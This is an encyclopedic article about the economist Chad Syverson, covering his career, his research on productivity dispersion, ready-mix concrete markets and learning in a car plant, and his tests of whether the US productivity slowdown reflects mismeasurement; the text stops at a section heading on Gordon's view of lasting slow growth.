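# Chad Syverson: career, productivity research and work on AI

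## Syverson's training, posts and field of study

Chad Syverson is an economist at the University of Chicago Booth School of Business who studies productivity, or how much output a producer gets from its labor, machinery and materials. His field is industrial organization, the branch of economics that studies how firms compete and how markets are structured. He became known in the field for close studies of ready-mix concrete plants and, later, a car factory. Since 2017 he has also written about artificial intelligence, beginning with a working paper with the economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Daniel Rock.

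Syverson's work on concrete is closely related to his work on AI. In *Unpacking the mysteries of productivity*, a McKinsey Global Institute podcast from around 2024, he argued that living standards can keep rising over the long run only if productivity does. If annual productivity growth slows by one percentage point, growth in GDP per person should slow by about one point too. Most large economic claims about AI amount to a claim that it will raise productivity growth. Whether it does depends a good deal on how fast individual firms learn to use the technology and what else they have to change when they adopt it. Syverson had worked on questions of that kind for more than fifteen years before he wrote about AI.

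### From engineering to economics

Syverson studied mechanical engineering at the University of North Dakota. He told the McKinsey Global Institute that he chose it because people tell high school students who are good at science and math to become engineers, and because he liked airplanes, though he did not quite understand what a mechanical engineer did. The degree required a course in the principles of microeconomics, which he enjoyed enough to take macroeconomics, a course he did not need. On February 18, 1994, he heard a speech and left certain that he wanted to be an economist, although a year later he could not remember what the speaker had said. He still finished the engineering degree and earned a second one in economics, both in 1996.

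He also worked briefly as an engineer at Loral Defense Systems and Unisys. The Economic Strategy Group's *Chad Syverson* profile places this "brief stint" between North Dakota and his doctorate. The IGC, a research center on growth in developing countries, instead describes him as a "mechanical engineer co-op", the American term for a paid placement that students take as part of a degree. He would have had little time for a longer engineering job, since he already had a master's degree in economics from the University of Maryland by 1998.

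He received his PhD from Maryland in 2001, with John Haltiwanger and John Shea as advisers. Haltiwanger had studied how much of a country's productivity growth comes from business moving to its more productive plants, and he and Syverson later wrote papers together. Syverson described the field at that time in *Chad Syverson*, Steelman's (2018) interview with him for the Richmond Federal Reserve's magazine *Econ Focus*. Economists knew that some firms were far more productive than others in the same line of business, and they had many explanations but little evidence to choose among them.

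Syverson attributes his choice of subject to his engineering background. "I like to visit factories and investigate how things are put together," he says in his Chicago Booth profile, adding that he is interested in what can go wrong and why some companies do better than others. He studies these questions across whole industries, whereas an engineer would ask them about one product or production line. Data on whole industries are much coarser, so a fair part of his research consists of finding settings with more detailed data.

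### Chicago, the journals and the statistical agencies

The University of Chicago's economics department hired Syverson in 2001, and he moved to the Booth School in 2008. There he held the J. Baum Harris professorship from 2013 to 2018 and the Eli B. and Harriet B. Williams professorship from 2018 to 2020, and he has held the George C. Tiao Distinguished Service professorship since 2020. In 2025 he also became deputy director of the Becker Friedman Institute, the university's economic research institute. The university appointed John List, one of his co-authors on the car-factory study, as the institute's director at about the same time.

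Syverson has edited three journals, and all three posts appear to be over. In 2012, according to the NBER, he was an associate editor of five journals, including the *Journal of Industrial Economics* and the *RAND Journal of Economics*, and he later became an editor of both. By June 2018 he had left the editorship of the *Journal of Industrial Economics* but was still an editor of the *RAND Journal*, a post he had held since about 2015 or earlier. He also edited the *Journal of Political Economy*, which Chicago publishes and which is among the most prestigious journals in economics. An older Chicago Booth page about him lists him as an editor there while he held the Williams chair, so he had started by 2020. The school now lists him as a former editor.

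His main affiliation outside the university is with the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private network of economists whose working papers are usually where American economics research first appears. He is a research associate in three of its programs: industrial organization; productivity, innovation and entrepreneurship; and environment and energy economics. He wrote *Microeconomics*, an intermediate-level textbook, with two Chicago colleagues, Austan Goolsbee and Steven Levitt. It came out in 2013 and reached its fourth edition in 2024.

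Syverson has also worked with the agencies that produce economic statistics. He chaired the board of the Chicago Census Research Data Center, where researchers can work with the Census Bureau's confidential files. He sat on several committees of the National Academies, the body that advises the US government on science. One of these committees wrote the National Academies' *Reengineering the Census Bureau's Annual Economic Surveys* (2018), a review of the design and running of eleven business surveys. In April 2022 the Census Bureau (2022) appointed him to its Scientific Advisory Committee for three years. His term ended about two months early because the Secretary of Commerce terminated the committee on February 28, 2025, saying it had fulfilled its purposes.

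Syverson is a fellow of the Econometric Society, an international association of economists who use mathematical and statistical methods. In 2025 the Industrial Organization Society gave him its Distinguished Fellow award. Earlier recipients include Oliver Williamson and Jean Tirole, who both later won Nobel prizes. The award notice, *2025 IIOC Awards Recipients*, cites his work on productivity, market structure and entry deterrence (how established firms keep newcomers out), and credits it with also influencing macroeconomics and trade.

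Analysis Group, a consulting firm that supplies economists as experts in legal disputes, lists Syverson among its affiliates. According to the firm's *Chad Syverson* profile, clients have retained him in several engagements and he has given deposition testimony in antitrust litigation. This outside interest is most relevant to his papers on mergers and market power, where companies have a financial stake in the findings, and much less relevant to his work on the productivity slowdown or AI.

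### What plant records add to industry averages

Governments publish productivity figures for industries and whole economies. To produce them, agencies such as the Census Bureau ask individual establishments (plants, stores, mines) what they sold, whom they employed and what they bought. The Bureau keeps the answers confidential but lets approved researchers use them under supervision. De Loecker and Syverson (2021) recall in *An Industrial Organization Perspective on Productivity* that only a few large datasets of this kind existed at the turn of the century, and few researchers had access to them. Syverson was finishing his doctorate then, and the Census Bureau issued his earliest papers as working papers in 2001.

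An industry's average productivity may rise because every plant improved, or because the worst plants closed and their customers went elsewhere. The average doesn't show which of these happened, whether the plants are alike, whether this year's leaders will lead next year, or which plants survive. Economists can find out by using plant records to follow each producer from year to year.

The records also allow comparisons that no published table does. Syverson, Michael Greenstone and John List used nearly 1.2 million plant observations from 1972 to 1993 to estimate what the US Clean Air Act cost manufacturers. The law is strictest for polluting plants in counties where the air fails federal limits, so they compared those plants with others in the same industries in counties that met the limits, and with plants in cleaner industries that were exempt everywhere. Syverson (2012) reports in *The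 Sources and Consequences of Productivity Differences* that polluting plants in the failing counties got 4.8 percent less output from the same inputs, a loss of roughly $21 billion a year in 2010 dollars. The estimate covers plants that stayed open. The effect would have been very hard to find in industry averages, which mix regulated and unregulated plants.

Syverson has also used data more detailed than plant-level records. The Commodity Flow Survey records the contents, value, weight and destination of a random sample of shipments from a random sample of American establishments. Syverson and his co-authors linked it to Census ownership records to identify whether goods stayed inside a company or left it.

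These data are best for manufacturing, where output is easiest to count, and much thinner for services, where output can be hard even to define, as it is for banks. Confidentiality rules restrict what researchers may publish and who may check it. The most awkward problem is that the records usually give a plant's revenue, not the number of units it made.

### Measuring productivity

Labor productivity is output per hour worked. Total factor productivity (TFP) is output per unit of all measured inputs combined. Labor productivity is easier to calculate, but it can mislead when one producer has more machinery than another.

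| Plant | Hours worked | Units of capital | Blades made | Labor productivity | TFP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 100 | 100 | 1,000 | 10 | 10 |
| B | 100 | 400 | 2,000 | 20 | 10 |
| C | 100 | 100 | 2,000 | 20 | 20 |

B and C both have twice A's labor productivity. But B also has four times as much machinery as A, and after accounting for that, B is no more efficient than A. C is more efficient than A because it produces more from the same inputs.

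To calculate TFP an economist has to add hours to machines, which have no common unit. The usual method, which Syverson (2010), in *What Determines Productivity?*, sets out, is to multiply the inputs together after raising each to a power:

TFP = Y / (K^a × L^b × M^c)

Here Y is output, K capital, L labor and M materials. Each exponent is the percentage by which output rises when that input alone rises by one percent. The table leaves out materials and sets the other two exponents at one half, so B's combined input is the square root of 100 × 400, or 200, and its TFP is 2,000 / 200 = 10. Economists can't observe the exponents in real data, so they often estimate them from each input's share of total costs. This works if firms minimize their costs and if doubling every input would double output.

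Syverson calls it a fallacy that a firm can raise its productivity, the ratio of output to inputs, simply by cutting inputs. The workers who leave were presumably producing something, so output would fall too. If A halved its hours to 50 and its output fell to 400 blades, its labor productivity would drop from 10 blades per hour to 8.

TFP is also a residual, the part of output that the measured inputs do not explain, and economists have long called it a measure of their ignorance. It includes the effects of better management, of workers' skill if the data count only hours, and of prices if output is measured in revenue. Suppose the table's output figures were dollars of revenue instead of blades, and C charged twice A's price because it had no competitor nearby. The two plants would then be making the same number of blades from the same inputs, and C's apparent advantage would come from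 market power. De Loecker and Syverson therefore distinguish TFP based on revenue from TFP based on physical quantity, and they regard the methods for deriving the second from the first as imperfect.

Productivity dispersion is the spread in productivity among producers in the same industry. Economists usually measure it by comparing the plant at the 90th percentile with the plant at the 10th. In a typical American manufacturing industry, the TFP ratio between them is about two to one, the same as between C and A. The spread matters for the whole economy because customers can switch from less productive producers to more productive ones. If A closed and C took over A's customers without losing efficiency, their average output per hour would rise from 15 blades to 20, even though neither plant had become more productive.

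Intangible capital means lasting productive assets without physical form, such as trained staff, redesigned processes and management know-how. Firms spend heavily on it, but it seldom appears in the data as an input, and much of its contribution therefore looks like TFP.

A general purpose technology spreads across many industries, keeps improving and prompts further inventions. Electricity is the standard example, and it too depended on intangible capital. Syverson, drawing on work by the economic historian Paul David, told Steelman that factory owners at first just replaced the steam engine with an electric motor. They made larger gains once they realized that every machine could have its own small motor and that the work no longer had to be arranged on several floors around a single power source.

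## Why some firms are far more productive than others

The two-to-one productivity gap between strong and weak plants in the same industry comes from *Product Substitutability and Productivity Dispersion* (Syverson 2004), which used the 1977 Census of Manufactures to compare roughly 200,000 plants in 443 narrowly defined industries. For each industry, Syverson subtracted the natural logarithm of the 10th-percentile plant's TFP (its output per unit of all measured inputs) from that of the 90th-percentile plant. The difference averaged 0.651. A difference between logarithms is the logarithm of a ratio, so this corresponds to a TFP ratio of e^0.651, or 1.92.

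Some industries have much wider gaps. Syverson reports in *What Determines Productivity?* that the standard deviation of the log difference across industries is 0.173, so an industry one standard deviation above the average has a ratio of about 2.3. The gaps also last. A plant whose TFP is 10 percent above its industry's average is typically still 6 to 8 percent above it a year later.

Errors in the records must account for part of the gap, since a plant that misreports its hours or sales will look more or less productive than it is. But they are unlikely to account for most of it, because plants that look more productive are also more likely to stay in business. Economists have found this in almost every country, period and industry they have examined.

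The gap has probably grown since 1977. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *A Joint Project* compares plants at the 75th and 25th percentiles in 86 broader manufacturing industries. Their average TFP ratio rose from 1.59 in 1987 to 1.70 in 2021. When larger plants are given more weight, the ratio rose only from 1.58 to 1.63, so much of the increase seems to have been among smaller plants. Syverson told Steelman in 2018 that economists did not really know whether technology, policy or both had widened the gap.

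### Competition among concrete plants

An efficient plant can undercut its rivals and still make a profit. If customers cared only about price and could switch suppliers freely, it would take business from inefficient plants until they closed, and most of the productivity gap would disappear. Economists had mostly looked for explanations inside the plant, such as its technology or its managers' skill. Syverson proposed that customers were also part of the explanation, because inefficient plants survive where customers find it hard to switch suppliers.

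He tested this on ready-mix concrete, which arrives wet in a truck with a revolving drum. Concrete is heavy and cheap, and it hardens if the truck takes too long. Syverson notes in *Ready-Mixed Concrete* that the average shipment in concrete's product category traveled 32 miles in 2002, compared with 546 miles for all goods. Each city is therefore nearly a separate market, and the United States has hundreds of these markets, with producers making nearly the same product in nearly the same way.

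Builders buy 94 percent of the concrete industry's output, so the amount of construction in a city largely determines how many concrete plants it can support. But concrete makes up only about 3 percent of what builders spend on materials, so cheaper concrete would do little to increase construction. If cities with more construction have more productive concrete plants, an economist can therefore be fairly confident that construction affected the plants and not the other way round.

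Where there is a lot of construction in a small area, concrete plants are close together, so a contractor who gets a high quote can call another plant a few miles away. Where construction is sparse, the next plant may be too far off, and the contractor has to pay the high price. An inefficient plant can therefore survive in a sparse market, but in a dense one it loses customers, fails to cover its fixed costs and closes. Productivity among the remaining plants in a dense market should then have a higher minimum, a higher average and a smaller spread. Syverson (2004), in *Market Structure and Productivity*, found all three in census records.

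Backus (2020), in *Why Is Productivity Correlated with Competition?*, confirmed that concrete plants in more competitive markets are more productive, but argued that this is because competition pushes plants to improve, not because it closes the weak ones. If closures were the whole explanation, competition should mainly change the bottom of the productivity distribution, because closures remove the worst plants. Backus's results from the 1982, 1987 and 1992 censuses did not fit that prediction. A separate estimate, based on a model of when plants decide to close, also supported improvement within plants as the explanation. Inefficient plants do close more often than efficient ones, but competition did not strengthen that tendency enough to explain the difference in productivity between markets.

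In a footnote to the concrete paper, Syverson had written that both mechanisms probably operated and that he had not tried to measure their shares. Backus's evidence is the better guide to those shares because he designed his tests to separate the two mechanisms. It also means that part of the explanation lies inside the plant. Backus found some signs that plants in competitive markets specialize more and use more managerial labor, though he calls that evidence limited.

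Competition can affect firms even before a rival arrives. Syverson and Austan Goolsbee found that established airlines cut fares on routes that Southwest, a low-cost carrier, seemed likely to enter. Syverson told Steelman that the airlines were probably trying to secure their customers' loyalty in advance, perhaps through frequent-flyer programs, though he and Goolsbee had no data on those.

### The same test across industries

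Concrete is one industry, so Syverson also tested the idea on the 443 industries in the 1977 census. He began with a model in which a firm pays to enter an industry before it knows how efficient it will be. It then learns its cost per unit, c, and opens only if c is below a cutoff, c*. A plant that opens earns

profit = (c* − c + 2√(γf))² / (4γ) − f

Here f is the plant's fixed cost, and γ (gamma) is larger when customers find it harder to replace one plant's product with another's. A plant at the cutoff makes no profit. If f is 1, a plant whose unit cost is 2 below the cutoff earns a profit of 3 when γ is 1, and 8 when γ is 0.25 and customers switch more easily.

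When customers can easily switch between producers, efficiency is more profitable, so more firms pay to enter in the hope of turning out efficient. The added competition lowers the highest production cost at which a plant can break even, until the expected profit from entering again just covers the cost of entry. Plants that used to break even now lose money and close.

Censuses don't measure how easily customers can switch suppliers, so Syverson used indirect measures. One was a product's value per pound, since buyers can order light, valuable goods from far away. Industries with four times the value per pound had median TFP about 10 percent higher, and their plants differed less in productivity. Industries that made more varied products had wider productivity gaps between plants. By most measures of productivity, so did industries that advertised more.

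Together these measures explained only 7 to 12 percent of the differences in productivity dispersion between industries. They leave out some ties between customers and suppliers, such as personal relationships, so the true share may be larger. Industries more exposed to foreign trade tended to have wider productivity gaps, even though foreign competition would be expected to drive out the weakest plants. Syverson suggested that foreign producers might target industries that already had many weak plants.

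### Demand and the survival of new plants

Lucia Foster, John Haltiwanger and Syverson separated plants' efficiency from their prices in *Reallocation, Firm Turnover, and Efficiency* (2008). They studied industries where the census recorded both revenue and physical quantity, so they could calculate each plant's price and split its revenue productivity into price and physical productivity.

Suppose two concrete plants use the same inputs. One makes 1,200 cubic yards and sells them at $90 each, while the other makes 1,000 and sells them at $108. Both take in $108,000, so they have the same revenue productivity, although the first makes 20 percent more concrete.

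Actual plants tend to follow this pattern, with the efficient ones charging less. Syverson points out that revenue figures therefore understate how much plants differ in physical efficiency. The ratio of 1.92 is based on revenue, so it is probably too low.

Separating efficiency from demand also changed the account of why plants close. More than 30 percent of the concrete plants in one census are gone by the next, five years later, which is about normal for manufacturing. Earlier studies had linked closure to low revenue productivity, which reflects both a plant's efficiency and the demand for its product. Foster and her co-authors found that physical efficiency helps a plant survive, but that demand also has a large effect.

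New plants charged lower prices than established ones, so older studies made them look less efficient than they were. A new plant can be good at making concrete and still fail because it has too few customers. Suppliers build ties with contractors over many years, which Syverson calls "relationship capital." He cites a cement company president who told the Federal Trade Commission in the 1960s that a newcomer without such ties would lose money for three to five years.

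Customers also respond to quality in health care, though many economists doubted this. Using records from Medicare, the US public insurance program for older people, Amitabh Chandra, Amy Finkelstein, Adam Sacarny and Syverson found that hospitals that were better at treating a condition later gained more patients with it. Syverson told Steelman that half the heart attack patients did not go to the nearest hospital, and that the hospitals they went to instead were systematically better at treating heart attacks.

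### Learning in a car plant

Customers' choices help explain how weak producers survive, but not why some plants are better at production. In *Toward an Understanding of Learning by Doing*, Levitt, List and Syverson (2013) examined one source of such differences, improvement with experience. They used a year of data from a car assembly plant's information system, which recorded whether each step in building about 190,000 cars went right or wrong. Defect rates fell by about 70 percent in the first two months and by about 90 percent over the full year.

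Earlier studies of learning had usually tracked the hours or cost needed to make each unit, which shows how fast a plant improves but not whether the knowledge is in the workers or somewhere else. In this plant, a second shift started work about two months into production. Its workers had trained only by watching the first shift for one week, but they began at the low defect rate the first shift had reached by then. If the improvement had come mainly from individual practice, the second shift should have started with far more defects.

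Syverson described two further pieces of evidence to Steelman. The operations that often went wrong on one shift also often went wrong on the other, although different people performed them. When workers were absent, defects in their part of the line rose only slightly.

Workers still made many of the discoveries. Each team wrote its problems on a whiteboard, and managers had to visit the team and deal with them, for example by replacing a faulty part on the line or changing how workers passed information to one another. Levitt and colleagues concluded that workers were an important channel for knowledge, but that most of it was kept in the plant's equipment and procedures. A competitor that hired away the line workers would probably have gained little, which may be one reason good plants stay ahead.

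### Companies that own their suppliers

Knowledge of this kind may also explain why companies own plants at several stages of production. *Why Do Firms Own Production Chains?*, by Atalay, Hortaçsu and Syverson, found from records of individual shipments that about half of the supplying plants sent nothing to their own company's plants further down the chain. This does not fit well with the usual explanation, that a carmaker, for example, buys a tire factory to secure its supply of tires.

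They infer that the owners mainly move intangible inputs, such as management skills, production techniques and customer lists. These can move in either direction, so a carmaker might teach its tire factory to manage inventory while buying its tires elsewhere. The evidence for such transfers is indirect, since shipment records could not show them. After a change of owner, a plant comes to resemble the acquiring firm in several ways. Transfers of know-how would produce this resemblance, but the new owner could also produce it by reassigning products or customers among its plants.

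Hortaçsu and Syverson (2007), in *Cementing Relationships*, studied mergers between makers of concrete and makers of cement, the powder that binds it. Concrete plants owned by cement companies were more productive on average than independent plants nearby, but not significantly more productive than plants owned by other concrete firms with similar local sales. The advantage appears to come mainly from running several plants in one area rather than from owning the cement supplier. With several plants, a single office can dispatch all the trucks and send each order to the plant best able to fill it.

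### Management practices

Nicholas Bloom and John Van Reenen have done the most to measure a rival explanation, that some firms are better managed. In a 2007 study, their team telephoned managers at more than 700 medium-sized firms in the United States, Britain, France and Germany. The interviewers asked open questions about 18 practices, such as how the firm promoted people, and scored the answers without telling the managers they were being scored. Different interviewers scored more than 60 of the firms a second time, and the two sets of scores had a 0.73 correlation.

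Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of management scores was associated with 3.2 to 7.5 percent higher TFP. The gap between firms at the 25th and 75th percentiles of TFP was 32 percent, so management could account for 10 to 23 percent of it. In 2018, Syverson gave Steelman a similar guess of 15 to 25 percent.

The scores alone do not prove that good management raises productivity, since successful firms might have more time and money for fashionable practices. Bloom and Van Reenen tried to rule this out by using only differences in management that they could trace to competition or to a founder's eldest son inheriting the top job, and the estimated effect grew. But this method assumes that competition raises productivity only through management, which the studies of concrete producers give some reason to doubt.

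Randomized trials provide stronger evidence. In one, Bloom and his colleagues provided consultants to textile plants in India. They also asked managers at 28 plants why they had not adopted the recommended practices. Some had never heard of the practices, some thought they would not work at their plants, and others said they had no time. Later, many of the managers who still had not adopted them said that the practices would not work or that they had no time.

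Copying a more productive firm is also hard. Syverson gives his students the example of Southwest, which United and Delta tried to imitate with low-cost carriers called Ted and Song. In his account, they copied a few visible features but missed many of the less visible ones that made those features work, and both ventures failed.

### Misallocation

Chang-Tai Hsieh and Peter Klenow (2009) attributed much of the problem to causes outside the firm, such as taxes, regulations or favoritism in lending, which can keep workers and capital in plants that use them poorly. Syverson cites their finding that the plant at the 90th percentile in China and India had, on average, more than five times the TFP of the plant at the 10th. They calculated that allocating labor and capital among plants as efficiently as the United States did would raise manufacturing TFP by 30 to 50 percent in China and 40 to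 60 percent in India.

Those estimates depend on how Hsieh and Klenow interpret revenue productivity. In their model, a plant that becomes more efficient lowers its price in exact proportion, so its revenue per unit of input stays the same. They therefore attribute any difference in revenue productivity between plants in the same industry to some distortion, such as a subsidy.

Haltiwanger, Robert Kulick and Syverson objected in *Misallocation Measures* (2018) that this follows only under strict assumptions about demand and costs. Suppose a plant becomes 10 percent more efficient but cuts its price by only 5 percent, because it can keep its customers without a larger cut. Its revenue per unit of input rises by 4.5 percent, and Hsieh and Klenow's method counts that as a distortion although nothing has interfered with the market. Haltiwanger, Kulick and Syverson tested the assumptions on data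 that recorded prices and quantities separately, and found that they did not hold. China and India may still have a great deal of misallocation. But the method can count ordinary differences in demand as misallocation, so its estimates of the gains are much less reliable than they look.

### How far the case studies generalize

Syverson told Steelman that people joke about the "ketchup literature" and the "yogurt literature" in industrial organization, and that they make the same joke about his work on concrete. He answered that customers' ability to switch probably affects productivity in many industries, and that concrete is just where he could measure the effect best. The study of 443 industries found an effect in the same direction. But it explained only a modest part of the differences between industries, so it gives less reason to expect an effect of the same size elsewhere.

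Economists had long worried that a company owning both cement and concrete plants would cut off rival concrete makers' supplies or raise their costs, and they treated these industries as the leading example of the danger. Hortaçsu and Syverson found little evidence of this harm over several decades. Syverson also defends the study of cement mergers by arguing that if the harm did not appear where economists most expected it, they should think it less likely in other industries too. This is reasonable, but an industry in which two or three firms control a vital input might behave differently.

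Syverson would like researchers who write case studies to spell out the general lesson and perhaps write a companion paper that tests it more widely. He also thinks his field is too quick to dismiss research that covers more than one industry. The car-plant study would benefit from such a companion because it covers only one factory, which had a formal system for collecting what its workers discovered. A law firm or a software company may keep far more of its knowledge in its employees' heads.

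## Whether the productivity slowdown was real and would last

Output per hour in American business grew by 2.8 percent a year from 1995 to 2004, but by only 1.3 percent a year from 2005 to the third quarter of 2015. Growth had slowed once before, from 2.7 percent a year in 1947–1973 to 1.5 percent in 1974–1994. In *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the U.S. Productivity Slowdown*, Syverson (2016) noted that losing 1.5 points of growth a year for 25 years would make a 45 percent difference to income per person. The recession of 2008–09 does not explain the drop, which began several years earlier.

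Economists disagreed about whether the slowdown had really happened and, if it had, whether it would last. Syverson took part in both disputes.

### How much output was missing

Syverson began by calculating how much more the country would have produced if productivity had kept growing at its earlier pace. Growth per quarter had fallen from 0.711 percent to 0.330 percent, a difference of 0.381 points. Over the 43 quarters from the end of 2004 to the third quarter of 2015, this compounds to

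1.00381^43 = 1.178

Output would therefore have been 17.8 percent higher with the same hours of work. Annualized GDP was $18.06 trillion, so the missing output came to about $3.2 trillion.

This calculation applies the slowdown in business productivity to the whole economy, although about a quarter of GDP comes from government, households and farms. A rougher measure that covers the whole economy gives a quarterly difference of 0.324 points and missing output of 15 percent of GDP, or $2.7 trillion a year ($8,400 per person). Syverson used this lower figure in the working paper because it left less for mismeasurement to explain. The published version (Syverson 2017) puts the missing output at $3 trillion or more.

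In June 2018 Syverson told Steelman that the shortfall was about $4 trillion, or $12,000 per person. This seems to differ from his earlier figure because of the time that had passed. By then the gap had compounded for about 54 quarters and GDP had grown to roughly $20 trillion, so the whole-economy method gives a shortfall of 19 percent, or nearly $4 trillion.

### The case for mismeasurement

GDP counts what people pay. Someone who used to buy film, a road atlas and an encyclopedia may now use a phone for all three and pay nothing extra, so GDP can fall even though that person is better off. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made this argument about Facebook, Google and Wikipedia, according to a commentary from the Mercatus Center. Syverson considered the argument plausible because people spend a great deal of time on such services, which suggests that they value them highly.

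Statisticians can also underestimate growth by mismeasuring prices. They calculate real output by dividing sales by a price index. If this year's phone costs the same as last year's but is much better, its price has effectively fallen, and an index that doesn't account for the improvement will understate growth. In 1996 a commission appointed by the Senate concluded that the consumer price index overstated inflation, partly for this reason.

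But errors like these do not necessarily produce a measured slowdown. If the statistics had missed one percentage point of growth in every year since 1995, measured growth would be too low both before and after 2004, and the drop would still be 1.5 points. To explain the slowdown, the errors would have to have grown after 2004 by enough to leave trillions of dollars of output uncounted.

### Four tests

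If the statistics were missing growth from digital technology, countries that make or use more of that technology should have had larger slowdowns. Syverson tested this with data from the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries. Productivity growth fell in 29 of the 30 countries, all but Spain, and the average fell from 2.58 percent a year to 1.38 percent. The size of the fall had almost no relation to the share of households with broadband. It also had no statistically significant relation to the technology industries' share of the economy, and the weak relation he found was due to Ireland.

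These estimates are imprecise because they are based on only about 25 countries. The margin of error on the broadband estimate is wide enough that a country with 30 percentage points more broadband could have had a slowdown half a point a year larger. The test would probably have detected a strong link but could have missed a moderate one.

Syverson next looked at the consumer surplus from internet access, which is the value people get from it beyond what they pay. Because most free digital services require internet access, this surplus should include the value of those services. He updated several published estimates to 2015. Four studies of broadband demand implied a surplus of between $17 billion and $132 billion a year, at most 5 percent of the missing $2.7 trillion.

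Syverson got a much larger estimate by counting people's time as well as their money. Goolsbee and the economist Peter Klenow had calculated that the internet's surplus could be worth as much as 3 percent of a person's income, if income includes the value of leisure. Syverson valued 10.8 hours of leisure a day at the average after-tax wage of $21.90, or about $86,300 a year, and added $42,100 of disposable income. Three percent of the total is about $3,850. He multiplied this by the number of people with broadband at home and subtracted the equivalent figure for 2004. The result was $842 billion, a little under a third of the missing output.

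Syverson valued leisure generously, but his estimate could still be too low. Goolsbee and Klenow's 3 percent figure came from 2005 data, before the iPhone, and he used it for both 2004 and 2015. This made the surplus per connected person the same in both years, so the total grew only because more people had broadband. The calculation would miss any increase in the internet's value to each user, but that value would have had to nearly triple to account for all the missing output.

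Another way to test the hypothesis is to ask which industries would have produced the missing output. The most likely are computer and electronics manufacturing, computer systems design and the information sector, which includes software, telecommunications and internet companies. Their combined value added, or sales minus the cost of purchased inputs, rose from about $855 billion in 2004 to $1.4 trillion in 2015, in 2015 dollars. Adding the missing $2.7 trillion would make the 2015 figure 4.8 times the 2004 figure. Employment in these industries hardly changed, so output per worker would have had to rise by 363 percent. In durable goods manufacturing, which had the fastest growth of any major sector during the 1995–2004 boom, output per worker rose by 83 percent.

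These figures are hard to believe, but they do not disprove anything. In *Why Hasn't Technology Sped Up Productivity?*, a Chicago Booth essay adapted from a 2017 lecture, Syverson acknowledged that he could not say empirically whether they were plausible. Some of the unmeasured gains could also have come from other industries.

His last test compared two measures of the economy, total spending (GDP) and total income. The two should be equal, but they differ a little because they come from different records. If companies pay engineers to build products and then give the products away, the engineers' wages add to income but no sale adds to spending. Income exceeded spending by an average of 0.4 percent of GDP a year after 2004, but it had also exceeded spending in every year from 1998 to 2004, when productivity was growing quickly. Profits and other returns to capital also grew as a share of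 income after 2004, while employees' share fell.

This is good evidence against the idea that free products caused the slowdown. It doesn't help determine whether faulty price indexes caused it, because both totals are in dollars before any adjustment for price changes.

Syverson concluded in the working paper that "much if not most" of the slowdown was probably real, though he allowed that the statistics might mismeasure particular products. He told Steelman more bluntly that the mismeasurement story "falls apart when examined." The paper's wording is closer to what the tests support, since they make it very unlikely that mismeasurement explains the whole slowdown but don't rule out that it explains part.

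### Price errors in manufacturing

Syverson later helped find a large error in official price data. *Why Is Manufacturing Productivity Growth So Low?* (Atalay, Hortaçsu, Syverson and colleagues, 2026) compares the prices consumers pay with the prices producers receive. The Bureau of Labor Statistics collects both, but it adjusts consumer prices for quality more thoroughly. For 36 of 273 consumer items, it estimates statistically what each feature of a product is worth, to separate improvements in quality from increases in price. It does this for only three narrow categories of producer prices, and government statisticians rely mainly on producer prices to calculate factory output.

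Televisions show how much this can matter. From 1997 to 2023, consumer prices for televisions fell by an average of 15.4 percent a year, while the price index for the American industry that makes them fell by 1.1 percent a year. That industry also makes audio equipment, but consumer prices for audio equipment also fell faster than the industry's index, by 4.8 percent a year, so the mix of products explains only some of the gap.

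For durable goods overall, annual inflation was 2.6 points higher on the producer side. The error in productivity is smaller, because factories also buy parts and machines whose improvement the statistics miss. If a computer maker's chips are better than the records suggest, it has used more input than recorded, which offsets part of the unrecorded output. Atalay and colleagues traced these purchases between industries and estimated that official data understate annual TFP growth by 0.65 points in manufacturing as a whole, 1.38 points in durable goods and 0.35 points in nondurable goods. Their earlier 2025 version gave higher estimates of 0.8 points overall, 1.7 for durable goods and 0.4 for nondurable goods.

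A companion paper, *Quality Adjustment in Industry Deflators Strengthens Estimated Innovation–Productivity Relationships* by Atalay, Hortaçsu and colleagues (2026), gives growth before and after the correction:

| TFP growth, percent a year | Official, 1997–2009 | Official, 2009–2023 | Corrected, 1997–2009 | Corrected, 2009–2023 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Manufacturing | 1.3 | −0.1 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
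| Durable goods | 1.9 | 0.3 | 3.3 | 1.6 |
| Nondurable goods | 0.4 | −0.3 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| Other industries | 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.8 |

The correction turns a slight decline in manufacturing productivity after 2009 into modest growth. But it raises growth before 2009 by about as much, so growth still slows by 1.5 percentage points, compared with 1.4 in the official data. Syverson's 2017 conclusion therefore still holds for manufacturing, because the hypothesis he rejected could be true only if the errors had grown.

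Other industries are a partial exception. Official data overstate their TFP growth because the equipment they bought had improved more than the records show. The overstatement was larger before 2009, and correcting it removes their small slowdown. This comparison splits the years at 2009 instead of 2004, so it does not directly test the 2017 conclusion. The correction to factory output also does not add an equal amount to national growth, because GDP already uses consumer price indexes for most consumer spending.

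The method also assumes that the consumer indexes are more accurate than the producer indexes. Atalay and colleagues acknowledge that the consumer indexes might exaggerate improvements in quality, though the few studies with detailed data on individual products, such as semiconductors, suggest that producer indexes miss real improvements.

Robert Gordon, a Northwestern University economist and the best-known pessimist about American productivity, accepted most of the corrections. In *Does the Import Invasion Explain the Disappearance of Productivity Growth in U.S. Manufacturing?*, Gordon and Ryu (2026) used data from Syverson to apply them to 18 of 19 manufacturing industries, and used other researchers' corrections for computers. This increased the measured fall in labor productivity growth after 2010 from 3.6 percentage points to 4.1.

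### Construction

According to official data, construction productivity has fallen for decades, but economists have long suspected that the price indexes behind those data are flawed. In *The Strange and Awful Path of Productivity in the U.S. Construction Sector*, Goolsbee and Syverson (2023) used physical measures of housing construction, which do not require a price index. By these measures, productivity was still falling or, at best, stagnant. Physical measures can miss improvements such as better insulation, but this result makes it hard to attribute the whole decline to the price indexes.

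They also found that builders had become less efficient at turning materials into buildings. States with more productive construction sectors did not gain a larger share of national construction and, if anything, lost some. In many industries, business moves toward more productive producers, as it does among the concrete plants Syverson studied earlier. Something appears to slow or stop this in construction, but state data are too coarse to identify it. Goolsbee and Syverson concluded that measurement error was probably not the only cause of the stagnation, which leaves open how much it contributes.

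### Gordon's case for lasting slow growth

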